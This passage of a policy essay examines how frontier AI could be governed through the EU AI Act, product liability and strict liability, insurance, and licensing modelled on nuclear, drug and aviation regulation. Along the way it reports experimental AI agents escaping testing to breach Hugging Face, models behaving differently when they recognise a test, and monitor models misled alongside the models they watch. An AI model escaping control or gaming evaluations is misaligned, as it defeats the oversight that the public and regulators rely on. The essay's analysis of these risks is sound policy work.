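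Officials have talked about much stronger measures. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, the Commission's spokesperson replied that it had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers.

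So the Commission has not fined either company, ordered measures against them, or compelled them to submit to an evaluation, including of Anthropic's Mythos models. Four months is a short time in EU enforcement. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission took two years to fine the social network X after opening proceedings. But a frontier developer can release several models in that time. The AI Office is also small for the job. Pisonero Hernández puts its staff at 140, of whom 40 work on AI safety.

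### Models that have not reached the market

The escapes raised the question of when the duties begin. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out unreleased research models, and a separate article also excludes them from the Act's scope, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out. Both escapes happened during testing. Lawyers told reporters that this puts them outside the Commission's authority, and Euronews's *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated the cases as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape at all.

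Virkkunen said on 9 October that the existing rules are adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). The law's text offers support for this view. The risk assessment in Article 55 must include risks from a model's development, and the duty to notify can arise during training. Both provisions would be odd if the law did not apply to a model before release. The Commission's guidelines accordingly treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run, and the duties continue from there. People familiar with the planned proceedings told Bloomberg that the escapes could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

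Another possible way around the research exclusion looks weaker. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. The agents did end up in the real world, but an accidental break-in hardly fits that definition.

If the escaped models were already on sale in the EU, the exclusion should not apply. If they were unreleased, the Commission would have to persuade a court that the word "development" in Article 55 outweighs an explicit exclusion. It would have a reasonable case if the company was preparing the model for the European market, but a poor one if the company never intended to sell it there.

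The Code helps only in part. Its rule on whether to proceed covers both development and use, so a signatory has promised to stop work on a model whose risks it cannot accept. But the Code is a way to show compliance with the Act and cannot extend the Act to a model outside it. The Act's preamble also exempts a developer's own model if it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Lawyers could disagree about whether this exemption covers a model that writes most of its developer's code.

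### What makes a risk systemic

The second difficulty is the definition of systemic risk, which determines what a provider must look for. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page reproduces the definition, under which the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale through the products built on a model.

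Hardly any of this is measurable. California's statute gives a number of deaths and a sum of money, while the EU has "significant". The word "specific" is a problem as well. Much weaker models can write disinformation or discriminate against job applicants, so on a strict reading these risks are not specific to the most capable ones. Yet the Commission's 2024 document gives both as examples, at least when they are "at scale". The definition also ties the danger to a model's rank. A model that can help someone make a pathogen today will be just as dangerous in three years, when newer models have left it far behind. (The compute threshold keeps such a model in the upper tier unless the Commission raises it.)

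The Code removes most of this uncertainty with a fixed list of four risks: weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. When enforcement began, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* listed the same four and added threats to fundamental rights, which the Code leaves each company to consider when it looks for further risks. So a provider could cover everything on the Code's list and still fall short of what the AI Office expected. Meta, which has not signed the Code, could dispute any of these risks.

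The loose wording has an advantage, since it covers the human-directed cyberattacks that California's definition seems to leave out. The larger gap is that each company decides for itself how much risk is too much. Two developers could test equally capable models, find the same danger and reach opposite decisions, with both correctly following their own frameworks.

### A frontier regime without a licence

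The chapter still contains a fair amount of product law. Providers assess their own models, they would be presumed to comply if they followed a future harmonised standard, and the last resort is a recall. But its most important parts belong to a frontier regime: a compute threshold, a short list of catastrophic risks, and a specialised regulator that can inspect the weights.

Some of the duties concern the company more than the model. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines a commitment that requires signatories to decide who oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance that the system works. Signatories must also give these people enough staff, money and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture". These duties are closer to bank supervision than to product law, which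 sometimes requires a quality management system but does not have regulators inspect a manufacturer's culture.

The regime does not require developers to wait for permission before releasing a model. The Commission can order a company to keep a particular model off the market as an interim measure, but it must first make a preliminary finding of a breach and show that the matter is urgent. If the regulator is still undecided, the model can therefore go on sale under the AI Act, whereas a licensing regime would keep it unreleased until the regulator approved it.

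The AI Office therefore relies heavily on what developers tell it. In an open letter that Uuk describes, The Future Society, other advocacy groups and researchers including Stuart Russell argued that the most demanding duties depend on providers' self-declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results itself. The powers of access would allow this, but as long as developers can submit a Model Report on launch day, officials will usually be checking a model that the public is already using.

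## Treating AI models as defective products in court

The AI Act relies on developers to check their own models and on officials to catch their mistakes. Product law also works through private claims. A carpenter who loses a finger to a badly designed saw can sue the maker even if no authority noticed the fault, and the risk of being sued gives makers a reason to design safer saws.

### What a claimant must prove

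In most American injury cases, the claimant has to prove negligence, meaning that the defendant did not take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the defendant is liable no matter how careful it was. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, gives the example of a tiger's owner, who in many places is responsible for anyone the tiger hurts.

Product liability is strict, but only for defective products. A carpenter suing over a saw must prove that the saw was defective, that he was injured, and that the defect caused the injury. American courts recognise three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a flaw in one unit, such as a cracked guard, while a design defect is present in every unit. A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a danger. In design cases, many courts require the claimant to show that the maker could have used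 a reasonable alternative. Judges must then consider what a sensible maker would have done, which is close to asking whether the maker was negligent.

All copies of a model are the same, so claims about AI mostly concern design and warnings. Suppose a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers and a patient dies. The family would have to show that a reasonably designed model would have refused to help. They would also have to show that the help made a difference, which is hard if the criminal was already skilled or used several models.

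Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, would avoid the argument about defects by treating advanced AI as "ultrahazardous". American law already imposes strict liability for ultrahazardous activities such as blasting with dynamite, where a serious risk remains however careful everyone is. Porcaro argues that testing and running advanced models is similar because their safeguards are bound to be imperfect. But he concedes that courts have traditionally applied this doctrine to physical harm, not to stolen data or financial loss.

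### Software becomes a product in Europe

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces a 1985 law and expressly counts software as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable use and any ability it has to keep learning after sale. A developer remains responsible for defects in updates it controls and for failing to supply an update needed for safety.

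The directive makes it easier to prove a claim. Once the family in the hospital case presents a plausible claim, the court can order the developer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the family only has to show that it is likely, and the court must then presume it unless the developer disproves it. The criminal's part in the attack does not reduce the developer's liability.

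Claimants can also establish a presumption of defect by proving that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage they suffered. They cannot use a breach of the AI Act's high-risk rules in this way until those rules apply, and that date has been postponed.

The directive has several gaps in its coverage of catastrophic risk. It compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and any data used professionally. The hospital could not claim for its ruined systems. The developer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence is plausible when a new model turns out to have an ability that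 no test revealed. Member states may remove it for particular categories of product.

A manufacturer is also exempt if it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Putting a product into service means using it commercially in the EU for the first time. A developer that first runs a model inside its Dublin office might be liable, but one whose experimental agents escape from servers in California probably would not be.

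Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies only to products that reach the market after 8 December. At least one member state, Austria, had not yet put a government bill before parliament five days before the deadline, as Januschewsky reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, which would have filled some of the gaps by helping claimants, including companies, sue for negligence under national law. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a developer's proven fault had caused the AI system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law.

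The dispute has since reopened. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while the centre-right answered that the AI Act was enough. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, wants the new rules to cover testing and development. In an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said that several members shared the concern that neither individuals nor European businesses are fully protected when a developer's experiments cause harm.

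### American courts and the AI LEAD Act

The main early US ruling, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, concerns a chatbot for entertainment. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son, who had talked with its chatbots for months, died by suicide. The company argued that the chatbots' words were protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold at that stage that they were speech at all. She let the product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, rather than the ideas expressed in the conversations. She also let Garcia pursue Google as the alleged maker of a component, a theory that could matter to any company whose model runs inside someone else's product.

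The ruling only allowed the case to continue. Character.AI later settled with the family through mediation, according to KFBK News Radio's *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million* (2026), so no jury decided whether the app was defective. Other judges may follow the ruling's reasoning but don't have to.

Florida's attorney general has since applied the same idea to OpenAI, a frontier developer. The lawsuit, filed in June 2026, treats ChatGPT as a defective product and cites a mass shooting at Florida State University, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*.

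Congress could settle whether AI is a product. The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill from Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, defines AI systems as products and would create a right to sue in federal court. A developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defect that makes it unreasonably dangerous. It would be liable for such a defect even if it had taken all possible care. The bill's definition of design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors", which would make it harder for a developer to argue that it never designed the ability that caused the harm.

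The bill covers financial loss as well as injury, and it would void contract terms that unreasonably limit liability. It would override state law only where the two conflict, and states could keep stronger protections. As the National Law Review points out, it would also apply to harm that occurred before enactment, provided the claimant sued afterwards, which may raise questions of fairness. Even so, the rules on defective design refer to the product's condition when the developer sold or distributed it, and they fit badly if the product was still in testing. (The SAFE AI Act, a newer draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.)

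Durbin and Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act on 29 September 2025. PolicySoup's page on the bill lists it as still before the Senate Judiciary Committee.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. The agents were experimental, so the state did not need to treat them as a product OpenAI had sold. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies instead on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the whole community, such as a factory's fumes drifting over a town.

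California alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, with their safeguards removed, in an environment they could break out of, while assuring the public that it had them under strict control. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Boone reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) that the state wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up profits from them. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

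If courts accept the public nuisance theory, they could order safer testing before anyone has died, which they can't do in an ordinary claim for compensation. Such a case might take a long time. California counties and cities sued lead paint makers for public nuisance in a case that began in 2000, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019.

A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, had already sued OpenAI over the same attack in September, as Lotz reported in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (2026). The suit relies on California's computer crime law and on a statute, in force since January 2026, that prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). Proving the crime itself may be harder, because the complaint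 alleges that OpenAI accessed the systems "knowingly", and the company says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

### How much a developer stands to lose

Liability is attractive because no regulator has to know in advance how safe a model should be. Legislators have struggled to define acceptable risk, and standards committees to devise tests for it. Under strict liability, the developer, which knows most about its model, decides how much to spend on safety and pays if it spends too little. Porcaro adds that judges and juries would not have to decipher the latest research to decide what counts as reasonable care. This advantage shrinks when the claimant must prove a defect, because the court then has to set a safety standard itself after the harm has occurred.

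The threat of a claim also deters a developer only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion plans a project with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion. But the developer cannot pay more than the $100 billion it has, so its expected payment is at most $100 million.

| Harm if the accident happens | Expected harm | Developer's expected payment, at most | Share it bears |
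|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $100 million | $100 million | 100% |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $100 million | 10% |
| $10 trillion | $10 billion | $100 million | 1% |

Suppose a safeguard costing $500 million would halve the risk. In the $10 trillion case, it would reduce the expected harm to society by $5 billion but the developer's expected payments by at most $50 million, so a company that cared only about money would not buy it. Developers have other reasons to be careful, including their reputation and their staff's own wish to survive, but liability adds little to those reasons at this scale.

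A much smaller harm can also exceed what a company can pay. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, citing legal and operational difficulties (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*). The AI LEAD Act would let claimants turn to the deployer when the developer is insolvent, and the EU directive allows member states to set up compensation schemes. Both could help victims of ordinary accidents. But neither a deployer, such as a hospital that bought access to a model, nor a national fund could pay trillions in damages, and no payment can reverse a mass killing.

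### Insurance, near misses and personal liability

One proposed remedy is compulsory insurance. If the law required the developer to carry $1 trillion of cover, the premium would have to be at least $1 billion to match the insurer's expected payout. By halving the risk, the safeguard would save about $500 million in premiums, just enough to pay for itself. An insurer would have good reason to inspect the developer and charge it less for safer work.

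Insurers price risks from past losses, and nobody has a record of AI catastrophes. Insurers can also go bankrupt. Cover of $10 trillion would be more than ten times the combined capital of the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure other insurers. American nuclear operators must by law insure themselves and contribute to a shared pool. Together these provide about $16 billion for an accident, and the law caps the operators' liability at roughly that level. A rule against training a large model without cover would also work much like a licence, with an insurer deciding who gets one.

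Courts could instead add punitive damages when a smaller accident, or near miss, reveals the risk of a catastrophe, so that developers pay for that risk while they still have money. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed a version of this in 2024. In the example, the expected harm exceeds the expected payment by $9.9 billion. If the developer can expect ten near misses, a court would have to add $990 million to each award to cover the difference. If there is only a one in ten chance of a single near miss, the court would have to add $99 billion, nearly everything the developer owns.

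Punitive damages work best when near misses are frequent and courts hear about them, but they would also give developers a strong reason to hide near misses. California already accuses OpenAI of withholding details of its incidents. The US Constitution also limits such awards. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, so a victim with $5 million of losses would normally receive less than $50 million in punitive damages. A judge would also need a credible estimate of how likely the catastrophe had been, which regulators lack.

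Personal liability targets the people who make the decisions. Florida's suit names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. Making an executive liable adds little to the expected payment. In the example, an executive with $10 billion would raise it from $100 million to $110 million. The threat may still change behaviour, because an executive can lose a personal fortune, while shareholders can lose only their investment. Companies often reduce that threat by buying insurance for their executives or promising to cover their costs.

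A company cannot serve a prison sentence for its chief executive. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that on 30 September 2026 several US senators from both parties called for criminal as well as civil liability for the makers and users of advanced models. Prosecutors would normally have to prove what a particular executive knew or recklessly ignored, which is difficult when hundreds of people build and test a model. Executives who fear prosecution may also prefer not to have warnings put in writing.

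## Licensing models borrowed from nuclear power, drugs and aircraft

Lawsuits and insurance make companies pay for the risks they create but let them decide whether to go ahead. Governments regulate reactors, medicines and airliners more bluntly, by forbidding a company to start until a public agency agrees that the product is safe enough. Most people who want to license frontier AI have one of these three industries in mind.

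In May 2023 Sam Altman asked a US Senate subcommittee for a new agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. A few weeks later Lucy Powell, then digital spokesperson for Britain's Labour Party, suggested licensing developers much as governments license medicines and nuclear power. Salvador (2024), in *Certified Safe*, lists Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jason Matheny of the research institute RAND as supporters of approval regulation. Salvador favours it because developers know far more about their models than governments do, competition tempts them to skimp on safety, and so few companies can afford a leading model that the regulator would have few applicants. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, find the nuclear precedent useful because reactors must have features that prevent accidents once they are built. For AI, these might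 be isolation from outside networks and barriers against copying the weights out.

### From application to fuel loading

A company that wants to run a reactor in the United States must convince the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that there is "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" for workers, the public and the environment. According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2024), a think tank that favours advanced reactors, this standard is the basis for all reactor licensing. Because the standard sets no numerical threshold, much of the licensing process consists of working out what it requires of a particular plant.

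The older route, described in the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*, requires a construction permit and then an operating licence. The company submits a safety analysis report, which covers the design, detailed site data, hypothetical accidents and the features that would prevent or limit them. NRC staff examine the local population, earthquakes and floods, the plant's response to those accidents, the company's technical qualifications and its emergency plans. An independent expert committee, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, also reviews the application. The staff write an environmental impact statement, and a public hearing must take place before the NRC can issue the construction permit. When the design is final, the company submits a final safety analysis report and the staff review the plant again.

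This is risky for investors, who may pay for a whole plant before learning whether it can run. Since 1989 companies have been able to apply instead for a combined licence, which authorises construction and, on conditions, operation. The company commits in advance to a list of inspections and tests and to the results that count as passing. The NRC lets the plant operate only after verifying those results. At that stage, opponents can get a hearing only by showing that the plant has failed or will fail the agreed criteria.

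A company can also shorten the process by using a design the NRC has already certified or a site the NRC has already approved, because the NRC does not reopen questions it settled at those earlier stages.

### Calculating the chance of a meltdown

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how often a nuclear plant will have a serious accident. Analysts choose an outcome to prevent, usually damage to the reactor core, and list the events that could start it, such as a broken cooling pipe. They estimate how often each event happens, trace the combinations of further failures that would lead to core damage, and add up the probabilities, as the NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* explains.

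Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation, and each of two emergency pumps fails to start one time in 100. If the pumps fail independently, both fail one time in 10,000, so a pipe break followed by the failure of both pumps damages the core once in 10 million years. If both pumps also depend on one generator that fails one time in 200, this happens about once in 200,000 years, roughly fifty times as often. Analysts therefore look especially hard for anything that could disable several safeguards at once. They also estimate the chance of human error.

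The NRC adopted safety goals in 1986. One, quoted in its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Reactor Risk*, is that a normally operating plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of dying from cancer. Since that is hard to calculate, the agency also uses simpler targets. *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment*, published by What is Nuclear, gives them as core damage less than once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation, and a large early release of radioactivity less than once in 100,000. If all 94 operating US reactors only just met the core-damage target, the country could expect one damaged core about every 106 years.

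The accident record is a reason for some caution about such figures. Five large power reactors have melted down worldwide, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. Chernobyl's design would not have got an American licence, but the Fukushima reactors were of an American type, and a single tsunami knocked out the safeguards of all three. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, complained in an older report that the calculations left out the spent fuel stored at plants, and that the NRC required owners to do the calculations without setting minimum standards for them. The NRC now has guidance on judging whether an assessment is technically adequate.

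The NRC considers estimates of core damage fairly reliable, estimates of how much radioactivity would escape less reliable, and estimates of deaths and economic losses the least reliable, partly because those harms depend on the wind.

Regulators had already approved dozens of nuclear plants before the NRC developed its first assessments of this kind in the 1970s. They had relied on wide safety margins and on defence in depth, which means using several successive barriers so that safety does not depend on any one of them. In a typical reactor, the barriers are the metal tubes around the fuel, a steel vessel nine inches to a foot thick, and a containment building of steel and concrete. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, both major investigations recommended wider use of probabilistic methods, according to a 1995 NRC policy statement.

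### Inspectors, shutdowns and fees

A nuclear plant's licence sets conditions on equipment, procedures, testing and maintenance. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at operating plants to walk the site and read the logs every working day. If they find a serious problem, the commission can order changes, suspend the licence or revoke it. In 1987 the commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room, and the plant stayed closed for two years.

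The agency has also hesitated. In late 2001 its staff drafted an order to close the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio for an inspection, because similar reactors had developed cracks. The owner asked for more time, and the agency granted it. When the plant stopped in February 2002, workers found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only about a centimetre of lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that concern for the owner's costs had strongly influenced the delay.

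The industry pays for most of this. The NRC's hourly rate for 2026 is $337 for its reviews and $154 for certain work on advanced reactors, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC news*. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Finalizes FY 2025 Fee Rule with Significant Break* (2025) gives an example of review work that cost about $9 million, or roughly 28,000 hours at the rates of the time. Each operating reactor also pays an annual fee of about $5.6 million, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Updates License Fees*. But an applicant spends far more producing its evidence. NuScale, which designed a small reactor, said it had spent more than $500 million and two million hours of labour on its application for a design certificate.

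According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2021), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated that, given a good application, reviews would take three to four years for a combined licence and six to seven years for both steps of the older route.

### Did licensing stifle nuclear power?

Donald Trump's executive order of May 2025, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, blames the regulator for how few reactors the United States now builds (Federal Register, 2025). Between 1954 and 1978 the country authorised 133 reactors that were later completed. Only two of those authorised since have entered commercial operation. According to the order, the commission bills by the hour, takes too long and tries to prevent even the most remote risks, while ignoring the harm done by the fuels that people burn instead.

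Evidence supports part of this. In the 1970s and 1980s, regulators repeatedly changed the requirements for half-built plants, and builders had to tear out finished work. The problem persists. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the NRC now concedes that some of the design changes it had to review while Georgia Power was building two reactors at the Vogtle plant "may not have been important to safety". Those are the two reactors the president counted. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Enabling High Volume Licensing of Advanced Nuclear Energy* (2024) identifies the safety report, the environmental statement and the mandatory hearing as the steps that most limit how many applications the agency can handle.

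The accusation about fees is weaker. The NRC has to recover a fixed part of its budget from the industry, and annual fees make up whatever the hourly bills do not cover, so a slow review costs the applicant more without raising the agency's total revenue.

Licensing cannot explain most of the missing reactors either. Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC issued combined licences for 14 reactors. Power companies completed only two, at Vogtle, where licensing took about four years and construction more than eleven. The owners of two more, in South Carolina, gave up in 2017 when their contractor went bankrupt, after spending about $9 billion. Serious work never began on the others, mostly because gas was cheap and demand for electricity was flat. Orders for new American reactors had also collapsed by the late 1970s, before the Three Mile Island accident, as demand slowed and interest rates rose. In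 a 2020 study of American construction costs, Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed much of the increase to site management and poor productivity, and only part of it to safety rules. South Korea also licenses its reactors, and its construction costs fell over several decades.

So licensing made American reactors slower and more expensive to build, which would have discouraged companies from investing in them. But the count of two reactors is a poor measure of how much the regulator was to blame.

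Congress and the president have since made major changes to nuclear licensing. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 told the NRC not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily and introduced the lower hourly rate. The 2025 order requires a decision on any new reactor within 18 months, enforces that deadline with caps on fees, and shrinks the Advisory Committee to its legal minimum. The NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) loosened the hearing rules from May. A new optional route, Part 53, took effect in April 2026, as Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* reports. It centers on risk assessment and lets applicants propose their own measures of risk, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings* (2026). NRC officials expect Part 53 to cut reviews to 18 months or less and perhaps halve the cost of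 applying, NEI Magazine reports.

In October the NRC also finalised a rule that lets applicants rely on earlier approval of a design by the Energy or War Department. A much larger proposal from July contains 17 changes, including letting companies start some building work before they have a licence. The chairman, Ho Nieh, hoped to have a final version ready for the commission around the end of 2026 or early 2027, which would miss the president's deadline of 23 November.

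The reforms are too recent to have a safety record. They also show how exposed a licensing agency can be to political pressure. In June 2025 the president dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson, although Congress had set up the agency to be independent.

### When the reactor is a model

Reactor designers can calculate how quickly a chain reaction will grow and how much heat the fuel will give off after shutdown, but AI developers have no comparable theory of what a model will be able to do. They can predict fairly well how its average error will fall as they add computing power, but not when it will learn to find flaws in banking software. Salvador points to abilities that seem to appear suddenly and proposes that developers estimate a model's abilities at set points during training. Some researchers think the apparent suddenness partly reflects how tests are scored.

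Still, safety analysts who understood reactor physics did not foresee every kind of accident. Before 1979 they concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe. At Three Mile Island that year, a small valve stuck open, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. Countries were already licensing reactors in 1965, so licensing did not require a complete list of possible accidents.

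The lack of failure rates is a bigger problem. Engineers have records of thousands of pumps, and each new failure improves their estimate of how often pumps fail. A developer can test a model as often as it likes, but the results hold only if real use resembles the tests. To show with 95% confidence that a safeguard fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, the developer needs about 30,000 independent tests without a failure, which might take an afternoon. Unlike a pump, though, the safeguard will face criminals who try thousands of wordings until one works and then share it. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, as Bengio and colleagues warn.

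AI safeguards are also prone to fail together. If a developer uses one copy of a model to monitor another, an argument that misleads the first may also mislead the second. Backup systems that share a generator have the same weakness, but engineers can trace that connection on a wiring diagram, and nobody has an equivalent diagram for an AI model.

According to the NRC, when a risk estimate is uncertain, regulators can either reduce the uncertainty or require margins and barriers large enough to cover it. An AI regulator, lacking reliable probabilities, would have to start with the second option. It could require, for example, that a dangerous model under test sit behind several barriers that fail for different reasons. Such a rule would have made it harder for OpenAI's agents to reach Hugging Face. It would be difficult to decide how much protection is enough, because engineers can make a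 steel wall twice as thick as the calculation requires, but nobody knows how to double the margin on a model's refusal to help with a weapon.

A reactor also stays in one place, so inspectors can find it, and shutting it down ends the chain reaction. A thief can copy a model's weights onto a few drives without removing the original, and a developer that publishes its weights cannot recall them. The NRC does license some portable dangers, such as the radioactive sources that technicians use to X-ray welds, but inspectors can count those, and each is in only one place at a time. Licensing works better while a model is in a particular building, during training and while the developer runs it on its own machines, but after that it depends on how well the weights are secured.

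The worst mismatch between reactor licensing and AI is timing. A reactor's first licence lasts 40 years, so a review of three or four years is tolerable. Leading AI developers replace their models within months, and even an 18-month review, which the president considers fast for a reactor, would take longer than most models stay at the frontier. Mark and Scher, who favour approval regulation, concede that administrative procedure may be too slow for AI. Fees would matter much less, since a $9 million review is small next to the hundreds of millions it costs to develop a leading model.

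Nuclear regulators partly address the problem of constant change by letting owners modify a plant without prior approval unless the change would raise the likelihood or consequences of an accident more than minimally. The July proposal would also let owners adopt some new methods of safety analysis without approval if the NRC has approved their process for checking such methods. An AI regulator could likewise approve a developer's testing procedure once and then allow routine updates without approving each one. Someone would still have to decide which updates were routine, as with the AI Act's exemption for planned changes.

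### Drugs, approved for one use at a time

Drug regulation began with something close to registration. In 1937 an American company, S.E. Massengill, sold a liquid medicine for throat infections after its laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance. The medicine contained a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to send evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug. The company could then sell the drug unless the FDA objected within 60 days.

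In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. She judged the evidence incomplete and kept asking for more, which restarted the review period each time. The drug turned out to cause severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. Salvador cites 17 cases in the United States, where doctors had received samples. In 1962 Congress gave the agency more time and required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. From then on, a company had to wait for the agency's approval and could no longer sell a drug just because the agency had not objected in time.

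Today a company first tests a drug in the laboratory and on animals, then asks the FDA to let it begin human trials, which the agency can stop. The first phase usually involves 20 to 100 people and looks for a safe dose. The second gives the drug to up to several hundred patients, and the third to as many as a few thousand, normally with a comparison group. The company then submits all the results and the proposed label to the FDA. The company carries the burden of proof throughout, so if the trials are inconclusive, the drug stays off the market even if nobody has shown it to be harmful.

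The FDA approves a drug in particular doses for the uses on its label, and can have unsafe batches seized. This is product law, but it works like licensing because the company in effect needs permission twice, once before testing the drug on people and again before selling it. An AI developer under similar rules would need permission to test a new model on a limited group of users and again to release it.

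Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined the comparison with drug regulation in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as minimum experiments combined with a government licence that depends on the results. They expect that simply copying it would suit frontier AI poorly.

The first difficulty in applying these licensing systems to AI is defining the product. A pill has a fixed chemical structure, while an AI model changes with its instructions, fine-tuning and tools. A drug is also approved for specific uses, and the company may not advertise it for others, though doctors may prescribe it for them. A general-purpose model has no list of approved uses, so nearly everything people do with it would be off-label.

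Carpenter and Ezell also think that regulators face uncertainty they cannot express as probabilities. A drug trial measures how often the drug harms the people who take it, so regulators can base a decision on the results even when nobody understands how the drug works. In this respect, drug regulation is a better precedent for AI than nuclear regulation, because researchers do not fully understand AI models either. But a trial cannot measure the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, and the main victims of an AI-assisted attack would not be the users in the trial. Harm from AI can also spread from one user or system to others, and a model's developer often shares responsibility with the companies that build on the model.

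Even drug trials miss some harms. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after approval, when a longer study found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. By then, millions of people had taken it. Staged release is still useful for finding common problems while few people depend on a model, and a developer can switch off a hosted model much faster than Merck could get pills back from patients.

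Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out requiring approval for AI, but they recommend learning from lighter forms of regulation first and improving the tests, arguing that the FDA took decades to develop its methods. Supporters of faster action could answer that the FDA learned largely from disasters, which is a poor method if a single AI disaster could be enormous.

### Aircraft, and makers who certify themselves

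Salvador prefers the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as a precedent. The FAA approves the design of an aircraft and all its parts, a step called type certification, and separately approves the factory that produces copies. Type certification suits AI in one respect, because every copy of a model is identical. For systems whose failure could destroy an airliner, the usual target is less than one failure in a billion flight hours.

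Under Salvador's scheme, a developer planning a training run above a large computing threshold would go through these stages:

1. The developer describes the model, forecasts its abilities and agrees safety and security measures. The regulator must authorise training before it starts.
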